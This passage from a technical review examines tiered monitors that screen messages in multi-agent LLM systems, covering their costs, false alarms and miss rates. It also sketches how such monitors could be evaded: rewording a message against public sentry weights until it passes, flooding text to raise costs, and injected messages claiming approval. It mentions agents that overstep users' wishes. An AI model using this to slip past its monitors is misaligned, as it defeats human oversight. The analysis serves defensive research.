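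MAS-Shield also recovered most of the lost accuracy when the working agents used other models: 94% with GPT-3.5, 91% with DeepSeek-V3 and 85% with Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max, which had the lowest figure, shares a developer with the sentries. This is consistent with related models overlooking the same errors, but one case is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues also tested teams of 10, 20 and 40 agents. They report that accuracy stayed close to the no-attack level when 10% of the agents were malicious, and that the defence still limited the damage at 30%.

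In an appendix to the current version of the paper, a consensus method called Aegean is more accurate than MAS-Shield in seven of ten comparisons. Wang and colleagues don't compare the two methods' costs, so it is unclear whether MAS-Shield saves enough to justify its lower accuracy.

### False alarms after each stage

In runs without an attack, the sentries alone had false alarm rates between 10.9% and 12.7%, depending on the topology. Adding the committee as a second stage reduced the rates to between 1.9% and 3.1%. The average fell from 11.7% to 2.6%, a factor of about 4.6, which is less than the order-of-magnitude reduction Wang and colleagues describe.

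The committee therefore cleared about 78% of the harmless messages it received and flagged the other 22%. It would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary harmless messages. Small and larger models probably flag many of the same harmless messages, so the stages' errors are not independent.

It is also unclear what counted as a false alarm. Even without an attack, the teams got about 9% of the CommonsenseQA questions wrong, and an auditor is supposed to flag wrong answers. If the researchers counted those flags as false alarms, the true rates are lower than reported.

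Wang and colleagues show that the whole defence limits the damage from these attacks, but they report no miss rate for either stage. Accuracy measures misses only indirectly, because a team can still reach the right answer after the sentries let a bad message through, for instance if the other agents reject it.

### Where the saving in time comes from

Without an attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time of a system with no defence, while majority voting added 48.0%. This 71% reduction in added time is the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that MAS-Shield reduces delay by over 70% compared with existing methods. Under attack, MAS-Shield added 25.6% and majority voting 46.7%, a reduction of only 45%. The gap narrows because more messages reach the committee when some are harmful.

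These percentages refer only to the time added by the defence. A complete run with MAS-Shield took about 23% less time than one with majority voting when there was no attack, and about 14% less under attack. Majority voting is the only other defence in the timing test, and a single auditor would be harder to beat on speed.

The test doesn't separate the time MAS-Shield saves by auditing fewer agents from the time it saves by screening messages with sentries. With the selection share set to 0.3, the system should audit one or two of the six agents. If the voting baseline checks all six, and the added time is proportional to the number of agents checked, voting on only two would add about 16% without any sentries, close to MAS-Shield's 13.9%. Selection alone could therefore explain most of the saving in clean runs. Checking this would require timing the committee on the selected agents with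 and without the sentries.

Still, keeping slow judges away from routine messages can save time. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a multi-agent defence, uses automatic gates that take about 5 milliseconds each and a verifier that judges every worker's output five times. In 1,920 runs with GPT-5, the verifier's calls averaged about 2.4 seconds and accounted for 46.5% of the time spent on model calls.

*ChannelGuard* also shows that an attack need not slow down a defended system. When a gate stops a run early, the later agents and the verifier never start, which made runs with injected instructions three to four times as fast. This design is sensible if the system should stop when attacked. However, a hospital that still needs its report would have to start again, so the system is only loosely comparable with MAS-Shield, which tries to complete the task.

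### Attackers who do not adapt

No attacker in the MAS-Shield tests places an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, or tries to make another agent send data or run code, so the tests provide little evidence about injected commands. A sentry might recognise such commands more easily than a subtle error in reasoning, or less easily if, for example, they look like a routine request from the manager.

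The attackers also don't adapt to the defence. A real attacker could download Qwen-3-14B, whose weights are public, and rewrite a message until the model passes it. If all three sentries are copies of that model, a wording that gets past one will often get past all of them, and the committee will never see the message. Drawing the sentries at random doesn't protect against this attack, because every sentry drawn is a copy of the same model.

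Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that sophisticated attacks, such as traps that rely on multi-step reasoning, may exploit the blind spots of small models and get a harmful message past all the sentries.

A sentry may also miss an attack because it sees too little of the conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues tested language-model judges on cascades in multi-agent systems, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. Judges that read one turn at a time caught 41% of the cascades, and those that read a window of ten turns caught 61%. MAS-Shield's sentries read the task and a single response, which is closer to reading one turn at a time. The two studies use different attacks, so the 41% isn't an estimate of what MAS-Shield would catch. But the gap between the judges suggests that larger sentries won't solve the whole problem, since some of the evidence lies in earlier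 messages.

### Results that changed and results that did not

The versions of the paper describe experiments with different numbers of auditors and sentries. An earlier appendix also includes an instruction for the honest agents to give the advice of more convincing agents the highest priority, which a later one omits. Any of these changes should affect accuracy at least slightly, yet nearly all the figures for CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and the simple facts are identical to two decimal places across versions. Wang and colleagues may simply have corrected their description of one set of experiments.

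The MMLU figures did change. Without an attack, the chain scored 96.23% in the appendix tables that use the name AgentShield and 77.14% in those that use the name MAS-Shield. One of the four types of attack is a "jailbreak" meant to make the other agents drop their safety rules. For this attack, each set of tables gives ten accuracy figures, five with the defence and five without. All ten differ between the two sets by a whole number of percentage points. In the chain, for example, accuracy went from 85.66% to 65.66% without the defence and from 94.80% to 74.80% with it. New experiments would almost never leave the decimals of ten results unchanged. Until the researchers explain this, the MMLU results deserve little weight. When the MMLU questions are excluded, MAS-Shield recovered 94% of the lost accuracy.

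Smaller inconsistencies affect other results. For the ring on GSM8K, the paper's first version gives MAS-Shield 74.17%, slightly above the 73.86% without an attack. The current main table gives 72.17%, but the comparison with Aegean still uses 74.17%. In the comparison of working models, Gemini's undefended results come from one type of attack, while its defended results come from the mixture of attacks. The collusion results also match the ordinary ones to two decimals, as described earlier, so we can't tell from them how well the two stages withstand a compromised auditor.

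An independent replication could settle many of these doubts, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later work often compares new defences with other kinds of detectors. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its defence with six, including G-Safeguard and BlindGuard but not MAS-Shield. In *OpenEvoShield* (2026), the strongest baseline that does not learn during use is INFA-GUARD, which distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have infected.

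### Other ways to decide what goes up

A sentry in MAS-Shield can give a message only one of two labels, so an obvious attack and a slightly odd sentence both go to the committee. *SafeHarness* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls instead of messages between agents, and its second tier labels each call safe, uncertain or unsafe. Safe calls proceed, unsafe ones stop immediately, and only uncertain ones go to the third tier, which checks whether the call follows from the user's request or from an injected instruction.

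This avoids a second review of clear attacks. However, one small model can block a harmless action without further review, so its false alarms matter more than a MAS-Shield sentry's. The second tier receives at most 500 characters of context about the task, plus the last five reasoning steps when available. This material may not include the instruction that caused the call.

An "uncertain" verdict is only useful if the model gives it when it is likely to be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses this with a series of judges, in which a weak model goes first and passes a case to a stronger one when it isn't confident enough to decide. A calibration procedure is meant to guarantee a chosen level of reliability for the verdicts each judge gives. With a two-stage calibration, the guarantee held 91% to 95% of the time in all five series tested, against a target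 of 90%. A simpler one-stage calibration fell short of the target.

The weakest judge handled most cases when the required reliability was low, and stricter requirements sent more cases to stronger judges. A developer could therefore choose the required reliability, which would then determine the escalation rate, whereas in MAS-Shield the rate depends on how the sentries respond to their prompt. But such reliability guarantees normally assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. An attacker has reason to write messages that differ from these, and especially to look for false messages that the weakest judge accepts with confidence.

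A defence can also update its first stage over time. *SHIELD* (2026) protects against inputs designed to waste a model's computing resources. Its last stage, which calls a language model, takes about 1.6 seconds per query, roughly ten times as long as settling a query at an earlier stage. One component looks for malicious text that the system missed in earlier rounds and adds it to a knowledge base, so the faster stages can catch similar text later.

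MAS-Shield's sentries could learn from the committee in a similar way, but the committee reviews only the messages that a sentry has escalated. The sentries would learn from its verdicts which alarms were unnecessary, but not which attacks they had missed. They might become more lenient and miss more attacks if they were trained on those verdicts alone. To find missed attacks, the system would also have to send the committee a random sample of the messages that no sentry had escalated.

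## The arithmetic of escalation: cost, delay, missed attacks and false alarms

How much a tiered design saves depends mostly on the escalation rate η, the share of screened messages that the sentries send to the committee. Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of MAS-Shield as the cost of the sentries plus η times the cost of the committee, and they assume that η is far below one. For $m$ sentries and $N$ committee members, the expected cost per message is

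$$C = m\,c_s+\eta\,N\,c_L$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of one sentry call and $c_L$ the cost of one committee member's call. The first term doesn't contain η because the sentries read every message.

### What a message costs

In Wang and colleagues' chain, the sentries escalated 11.6% of messages when there was no attack. At that rate, if three sentries check every message, a committee of six reviews the escalated ones, and a sentry call costs a twentieth of a committee member's call, the average cost per message is $3\times0.05+0.116\times6\approx0.85$ committee-member calls. This is about 14% of the six calls per message that full committee review would need.

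If the sentries escalated everything, the cost would be 6.15 calls, slightly more than with no sentries at all. The two designs cost the same at

$$\eta^{*}=1-\frac{m\,c_s}{N\,c_L}=0.975$$

so with cheap sentries, screening nearly always costs less than sending every message to the committee. The comparison with one strong auditor that reads every message is much closer. That auditor costs one call per message, and the tiered design becomes more expensive once η exceeds 14.2%.

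An attack can easily push η past that point. If one message in six is harmful and the sentries catch 97% of those, η rises to about 0.26 and the cost doubles to 1.7 calls. An attacker who only wants to raise the cost could fill a web page with harmless sentences that look suspicious, which would push the cost towards 6.15 calls, about seven times the normal level.

The one-to-twenty price ratio between sentry and committee calls is an assumption. Part of the saving is supposed to come from the sentries' one-word answers, but MAS-Shield's stronger auditors also answer in one word, so short answers save money only if the stronger auditors reason at length first. If a sentry call cost half as much as a committee call, the tiered design would cost as much as 2.2 committee calls per message, or 37% of the full committee's cost.

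### Two-stage classifiers in production

AI companies have published costs for similar systems that guard a single model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic stops its model Claude from helping users with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. By the formula, the first stage should account for $0.333/(0.333+0.1)\approx77\%$ of the total cost, which matches the reported share.

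In the MAS-Shield example, by contrast, the committee accounts for 82% of the cost, so a developer should try to lower η. Anthropic's researchers needed a cheaper first stage, so they replaced their original one with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no cost. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long background trial on real conversations.

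| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found / attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads whole conversations | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

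Escalation accounts for only part of the saving. The cost fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third rows, but a newer model and more efficient software would have cut it by a factor of three even without a first stage. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems, although they give no clear sign that the last system's low cost weakened it.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the original system, which also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The table shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because its baseline is their own version of the original design. The cost figures are more consistent. At 3.5% of the original overhead, the new system would add about 0.8%, close to the 1% in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

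### Average delay and the delay of an escalated message

If the sentries work in parallel and take $t_s$ seconds, and the committee takes $t_L$ seconds, the average delay is $t_s+\eta\,t_L$. An escalated message waits for both stages, $t_s+t_L$, which is longer than the $t_L$ it would wait if every message went straight to the committee.

If the sentries take 0.3 seconds and the committee takes 3 seconds, the average delay at $\eta=0.116$ is 0.65 seconds, but an escalated message waits 3.3 seconds. The five messages in the hospital's chain wait a total of 3.2 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds if a full committee reviewed every message. If escalations are independent, 46% of harmless runs include at least one wait for the committee ($1-0.884^5$).

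Screening saves less time when agents work in parallel, because the manager must wait for the slowest message. With five parallel agents, the sentries escalate at least one message 46% of the time, and the average wait is $0.3+0.46\times3\approx1.7$ seconds. With twenty, they escalate at least one 92% of the time, and the average wait is 3.05 seconds. A full committee that can judge all twenty messages at once would take 3 seconds, so the sentries would still save money in such a system, but no time.

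### Why the committee can't recover a missed attack

The committee reviews only escalated messages, so the detection rates of the two stages multiply. If the sentries escalate a share $D_1$ of harmful messages and the committee flags a share $D_2$ of those, the system catches a share $D_1\times D_2$ of harmful messages, which can't exceed $D_1$ however good the committee is.

Much therefore depends on how often all the sentries miss the same message. The table below shows results for three sentries that each miss 30% of attacks. In the middle row, they give identical verdicts with probability 0.39 and otherwise judge independently, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.39. This is the average correlation that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports among nine judges. The last column assumes a committee that catches 90% of the attacks it receives.

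| Errors of the three sentries | Attacks missed by all sentries | Attacks missed by the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| Identical | 30.0% | 37.0% |

Combining different kinds of detector can make their errors more independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. A developer who uses the working agents' models through a company's API usually can't do this, because a probe needs access to the model's internal activations.

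Another option is to give the first stage an easier question. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first tier only checks whether a conversation is about biology. A sentry in the hospital's system could similarly escalate every message that gives a reason to exclude a product. It would escalate more harmless messages, but calm wording would not help the false claim about the certificate get past it.

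### The second stage also loses attacks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for each stage of a deployed system. Claude Code is a programming agent, and its auto mode checks risky actions before they run. In the first stage, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same text and reasons step by step.

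| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged. It also cleared about 11% of the real dangerous actions and 4% of the synthetic thefts it received. The overall miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of these examples, no attacker was involved and the agent went further than the user wanted.

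In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A committee might make the same mistake with an injected message that claims the organisation's approval. Such messages worked very well in Xie and colleagues' tests.

Auto mode also checks handoffs between agents. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so even a task the user never asked for seems authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the work starts, and reviews what the second agent did before it returns its results.

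Giving a classifier more context can reduce missed attacks without simply making it stricter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic had not seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

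### What the collusion formula covers

An attacker who controls some auditors can get a harmful message past the first stage if the system happens to draw only those auditors as sentries. With $f$ malicious auditors among $n$, Wang and colleagues give the chance of this as

$$P=\frac{\binom{f}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\approx\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^{m}$$

This is the *SolidWall* formula for a panel in which the attacker must control every member. With 6 malicious auditors among 20 and four sentries, the exact chance that all four sentries are malicious is $15/4845\approx0.3\%$. The approximation gives $0.3^4\approx0.8\%$, which is higher because it ignores that each malicious auditor drawn leaves fewer in the pool.

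Both figures agree with Wang and colleagues' statement that four sentries give over 99% security when 30% of the auditors are malicious. But that percentage applies to a single message. An attacker who sends 100 harmful messages has a 27% chance that at least one meets only malicious sentries.

The formula also assumes that an honest sentry never errs. Suppose instead that each honest sentry misses 30% of harmful messages, independently of the others. A message now gets through if every honest sentry in the group happens to miss it. Averaging over all possible groups gives

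$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\binom{6}{k}\binom{14}{4-k}}{\binom{20}{4}}\,0.3^{\,4-k}\approx6.0\%$$

where $k$ is the number of malicious sentries in the group. This is about twenty times the figure for collusion alone. Most of the danger comes from groups with two or three malicious sentries, where only one or two honest ones remain to notice the problem.

In MAS-Shield's test set-up, the formula gives exactly zero. With six auditors and fewer than a third of them malicious, at most one is malicious, and one auditor can't fill three places. Under that assumption, any harmful message that passed the sentries in those tests passed because honest sentries missed it.

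### How small error rates add up

False alarms on single messages add up over a run, as in the AgentForesight tests. At MAS-Shield's average false-alarm rate of 2.6% per message, a harmless run with 20 audited messages has a $1-0.974^{20}\approx41\%$ chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. If they cluster in certain runs, fewer runs are affected, but each affected run has more of them.

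The same calculation makes some company reports hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto include a blocked action, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have a 10% chance of a block from false alarms alone.

When attacks are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the system flags few harmless messages. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and the system catches 90% of attacks and flags 2.6% of harmless messages. Among 100,000 messages there are 100 attacks, of which it flags 90. It also flags about 2,600 of the 99,900 harmless messages, so only about 3% of the flagged messages are attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

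This is harder to see in tests with many attacks. If one message in six were harmful, as when one of six agents is malicious and all send equally often, 87% of the same system's flags would be correct.

Missed attacks are also hard to find by random checks because they are rare. If sentries miss 2.7% of attacks, about one message in 37,000 is a missed attack. A committee that reviewed a random 1% of the passed messages would come across one in roughly every 3.7 million messages screened. Planting known attacks would measure the miss rate much faster, but only for the kinds of attack the developer thought of.

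Having people review the flags may not help either. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and in only about 5% once they had answered fifty or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, a person who sees mostly false alarms will probably stop reading them closely.

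### When a message is worth escalating

A developer can set the threshold by comparing the expected loss with and without a committee vote. Let $p$ be the chance that a message is harmful, $L$ the loss if it gets through, $a_2$ the committee's false alarm rate on the messages it receives, and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. A vote is worthwhile if

$$p\,D_2\,L \;>\; N\,c_L+(1-p)\,a_2\,F$$

Suppose a vote costs 6 cents, a false alarm wastes 2 dollars of work, and the wrong refrigerator costs the hospital 500 dollars. If the vote catches 90% of harmful messages ($D_2=0.9$) and wrongly flags 22% of harmless ones ($a_2=0.22$, roughly the rate for MAS-Shield's committee), the system should escalate any message with more than about one chance in 900 of being harmful. If the possible loss were only 5 dollars, the threshold would be about one chance in ten. Most of the cost of escalating comes from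 false alarms.

Such a threshold requires a detector that gives a score, rather than a sentry that answers only "pass" or "escalate". *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on a probe that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows low-scoring requests, treats high-scoring ones as attacks, and sends the rest to a language model.

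Their error measure weights a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as a point of missed attacks. By this measure, sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either detector alone. They also report beating Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, probably with a setting that escalated only about 2% of requests. The error ranges are wide and mostly overlap.

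The probe was weaker against disguised attacks. Used alone, it missed 8.6% of plain short attacks, the same as Flash. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. A lower first threshold would send some of the attacks the probe missed to Flash, at a higher cost, but those that still scored below the threshold would not reach Flash.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose thresholds with a statistical guarantee. Their judges predict which of two texts people will prefer and run in order from weak to strong, like those in *Localize-Then-Decide*. Jung and colleagues set each judge's confidence threshold by comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on a few hundred sample cases. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it as long as they can be 90% sure the true disagreement rate is within the target.

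Suppose the target is a disagreement rate of at most 10%, and 100 sample cases are above some threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on five of them, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold is acceptable. With six disagreements, the bound is above 10% and the threshold must stay higher. On a set of summaries, a series of judges that simply accepted verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% never reached 90% agreement in 1,000 trials, while the calibrated series did in 90.8% of them.

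To meet the guarantee, the calibrated judges gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the summaries and left the rest undecided, but an auditing system must do something with every message. In a test on chatbot answers, the version with the most reliable confidence estimates cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case, because it asked each judge five times. A version that asked each judge once cost about a third less than GPT-4 and decided nearly as many cases.

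When attacks are rare, the developer needs a bound on the sentry's miss rate rather than on its overall agreement with a human reviewer. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, a sentry that passes everything misses every attack but still agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. Bounding the miss rate requires testing on harmful examples. To be 90% sure that a sentry misses less than 10% of attacks, it would have to catch 22 out of 22 ($0.9^{22}\approx0.098$). For a miss rate below 1%, it would have to catch 230 out of 230. Even then, the result would hold only for attacks like those in the sample.

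## Cheap first checks that do not ask a model to judge the message

A language-model sentry judges a message largely by its wording, so an attacker can try different wordings until one passes. Other checks compare an agent's output with the rest of the group's, measure how strongly agents affect one another, or establish where a message came from. These checks need no extra calls to a large language model, so they could serve as the first tier of an escalation system.

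### Finding the agent that doesn't fit

A graph anomaly detector looks for an agent whose output is unusual for its place in the conversation. A small encoder first turns each agent's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A graph neural network then combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it receives messages from and gives each agent an anomaly score.

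In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from MAS-Shield's, train such a network on labelled attacks. They ran conversations in which they had turned some agents into attackers, so they knew each agent's correct label. After every round, G-Safeguard estimates the probability that each agent is compromised and cuts the outgoing channels of those it flags.

In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering CommonsenseQA questions, 29% of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers at the start. Three rounds later, the share was 46% without the defence and 27.5% with it. A detector trained on teams of eight agents also worked in larger teams, and it reduced the share from 51% to 12% in a team of 65. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku agents faced attacks through their tools, the share was higher with the defence than without it in all four topologies. In the star topology, for example,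 it was 25% with the defence and 17% without it.

G-Safeguard acts only at the end of a round, when some agents may already have adopted the false claim. In the hospital's chain, each agent sends only one message, so the editor would have delivered the report before G-Safeguard acted.

The need for labels is another problem. *BlindGuard* describes a test in which G-Safeguard learned from agents with malicious prompts and then had to find agents with false records in their memory. Its AUC was 0.60 to 0.64, down from about 0.95 in the main test. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacker a higher score than a random honest agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79 on the same task.

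BlindGuard needs only harmless conversations for training. It makes artificial attackers by adding noise to the embedding $x$ of a normal message:

$$\tilde x = x+\alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\epsilon\rVert}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift relative to the message's own embedding. The network learns to place normal agents close together and the shifted ones far away. Its inputs are each agent's own embedding, the average embedding of that agent's neighbours and the average embedding across the whole system. When the network is in use, an agent's score is higher the less it resembles the others.

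Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025; published at ACL 2026), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, also train their detector on harmless conversations. The detector embeds each token as well as each whole message, because a single embedding of a long message can hide a short malicious phrase. It averages over all the agents to get the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each message and token lies from that theme.

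The table gives AUC values from their tests, averaged over four topologies.

| Attack | G-Safeguard (needs labels) | BlindGuard | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt, CommonsenseQA | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Malicious prompt, MMLU | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Malicious prompt, GSM8K | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Misuse of tools | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| False memory, PoisonRAG | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
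| False memory, CommonsenseQA | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The new detector performs nearly as well as the one with labels, although two of its 24 results are below the 0.90 that Pan and colleagues claim for all settings. The word score helps only if the detector combines it carefully with the message score. Simply averaging the two reduced the AUC on tool attacks to about 0.48, compared with 0.91 for messages alone. Malicious words can shift the theme towards themselves, making honest agents look unusual. The full method weights the word score by how well it agrees with the message score.

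It can also show which words raised an agent's score, such as a request to find someone's personal details. Sometimes it highlights punctuation marks instead.

Both groups flag the three highest-scoring agents in every run, and in BlindGuard's tests exactly three agents were malicious. The AUC values behind the table are all multiples of 1/225, as they would be if each method flagged three of eight agents in each of 60 runs. If so, an AUC of 0.87 means the detector missed about 16% of the attackers and cut off about 10% of the honest agents. The operator of a real system doesn't know how many attackers it has. This rule would flag three agents even in a harmless run, so the tests give little information about false alarms.

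These detectors also treat the majority as normal, so once the analyst, the writer and the editor have all adopted the claim about the Nordal's certificate, an agent that still recommends the Nordal looks unusual. The claim is on topic from the start, so the reader's notes may not stand out.

### Measuring how strongly agents affect one another

CASPIAN, the detector from Venkatesh and colleagues, looks for a change in the whole system rather than an odd agent. For each pair of agents, it records what happened in messages, shared memory, tools and execution. Message data come from an embedding of the text, while execution data include running time, token use and errors. For each channel, CASPIAN then estimates the influence of agent $i$ on agent $j$ as

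$$a_{ij}(t)=I\bigl(u_i(t);\,v_j(t)\mid h_j(t-1)\bigr)$$

where $u_i(t)$ is what agent $i$ did this turn, $v_j(t)$ is what agent $j$ did, and $h_j(t-1)$ is a running average of agent $j$'s earlier behaviour. The function $I$ measures how much $u_i$ reveals about $v_j$ beyond what $h_j$ already reveals. In practice, CASPIAN predicts agent $j$'s behaviour from its own past and checks how well agent $i$'s activity explains the rest. If the analyst drops a refrigerator just after the summary arrives, the summariser will probably get a high score. This is influence in the sense of prediction, which doesn't prove that one agent caused the other's behaviour.

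Adding up the channels gives a matrix with one row and one column per agent. Its singular values measure the strengths of separate patterns of influence. CASPIAN tracks the two largest, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and gives an early warning if the sum $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, and $\lambda_1$ itself have all increased since the previous turn. The idea is that ordinary teamwork follows one main pattern even when it is intense, while in a cascade a second pattern becomes closer in strength to the first and agents reinforce one another by several routes.

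Suppose $\lambda_1$ rises from 1.0 to 1.2. If $\lambda_2$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and triggers a warning. If $\lambda_2$ rises only to 0.36, the agents are busier but the ratio stays at 0.3, so there is no warning.

The condition on the sum is redundant, because the sum must grow if $\lambda_1$ and the ratio both do. If those two rose or fell independently and at random, the warning would go off in a quarter of all turns. Much therefore depends on the tests that turn a warning into an alert. CASPIAN raises an alert immediately if the network contains a strong enough route and either the ratio has jumped or influence is spread over several channels. Otherwise it first checks whether the warning persists.

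As printed, the formulas for these further tests filter out nothing. The ratio counts as having jumped if its relative change exceeds its absolute change, which is always true when a number below one increases. A single link counts as a route, and the strongest link always passes because the test compares it with a weighted average of all the links. Yet Venkatesh and colleagues report that early detection changes when they alter the channel test or remove the route test. The program they ran must therefore differ from the printed formulas, so the code is a better starting point for reproducing the results.

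The test of CASPIAN used 2,908 runs, about a quarter of them harmless, with agents running on GPT-5.4. The table shows results for AutoGen, the framework on which CASPIAN did best.

| Method | AUC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Alert within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, ten-turn window | 0.763 | 61.2% | 44.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.802 | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| BlindGuard | 0.815 | 64.5% | 52.1% |
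| CASPIAN | 0.942 | 86.8% | 79.2% |

Across all frameworks and attacks, CASPIAN had an AUC of 0.906 and caught 79.0% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Both measures use the strongest evidence from a complete run, so they don't show what an operator would have known at the time. Only the last column measures live alerts (74.3% across all frameworks), and Venkatesh and colleagues give no matching false alarm rate for it. Five turns is also a long time in a short job such as the hospital's chain, which has only five messages.

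The comparison on a second framework, LLM Debate, contains an error. It lists CASPIAN's AUC as 0.915, but the detailed results for that framework range from 0.858 to 0.894, so no average of them can be 0.915. Another table lists 0.875, which seems more likely and is still well above BlindGuard's 0.802.

The claim of less than 1% overhead holds in all six timed conditions, where CASPIAN added 0.66% to 0.96% to the running time. The percentage is small partly because each turn took 13 to 30 seconds, to which CASPIAN added 84 to 287 milliseconds. The percentage would be larger in a system with faster agents, but CASPIAN would still avoid a sentry's model calls.

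CASPIAN needs records from every channel. With messages alone, it caught only 61.2% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. It also doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so a correct recall notice that made every agent revise its work might look much like a cascade. Venkatesh and colleagues leave attempts to evade this kind of monitoring to future work.

### Curvature as an early sign

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution*, describe the shape of the network by its curvature. Their paper appeared at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 conference. The curvature of the link between agents $i$ and $j$ is

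$$\kappa_{ij}=1-\frac{W_1(m_i,m_j)}{d(i,j)}$$

Here $m_i$ describes how agent $i$'s influence is divided among the agents it writes to, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps from $i$ to $j$. $W_1$ is the average distance agent $i$'s influence would have to move to match agent $j$'s. If two neighbouring agents write to the same agents in the same proportions, nothing has to move and the curvature is 1, which may indicate an echo chamber. If the agents one writes to are three steps from those the other writes to, the curvature is $1-3=-2$, which indicates a bottleneck.

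Either value can be harmless, so the method also learns what is normal by training two models on harmless runs to predict the next round's message embeddings and curvature. It raises an alarm if the combined prediction error is unusually large.

In simulated teams of 12 to 15 agents, with about 2,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful runs, the method had an AUC of 0.88 for attacks and 0.83 for failures without an attacker. It raised an alarm an average of 10.2 rounds before the first openly harmful message, compared with 5.8 rounds for a text-only detector. However, Luo and colleagues designed the attacks to contain no open violation in the early rounds, which makes long lead times easier to achieve. Curvature alone gave false alarms in 32% of harmless periods of close collaboration, compared with 7% for the full method.

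In the paper's table, removing curvature reduced the AUC to 0.75, while removing the link between the two predictions reduced it only to 0.81, although the text says that removing the link did the most damage. The table suggests that curvature is useful, at least in simulated networks with many connections. It doesn't help in the hospital's chain, where each agent writes only to the next agent. The curvature there is zero wherever the formula applies, whatever the messages contain.

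### Signatures and checks at the boundary

Some checks test a message's origin and form. Paul and Nandy tested four defences on the six-agent financial system described earlier. With message signing, each agent uses a secret key to compute a short code from its message. The receiver can use this code to verify that the key's holder sent exactly this text, and it sets unsigned messages aside. A provenance record lists the message's author, the task, and the agents that contributed earlier.

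Boundary sanitising checks everything that enters or leaves an agent. It tests whether the text has the expected structure and length, and uses a small classifier to look for instructions in what should be data. Of the other two defences, one limits which tools each agent can use, and the other monitors traffic for unexpected receivers, volumes or sequences. The figures give the share of attacks that succeeded for each point of entry.

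| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
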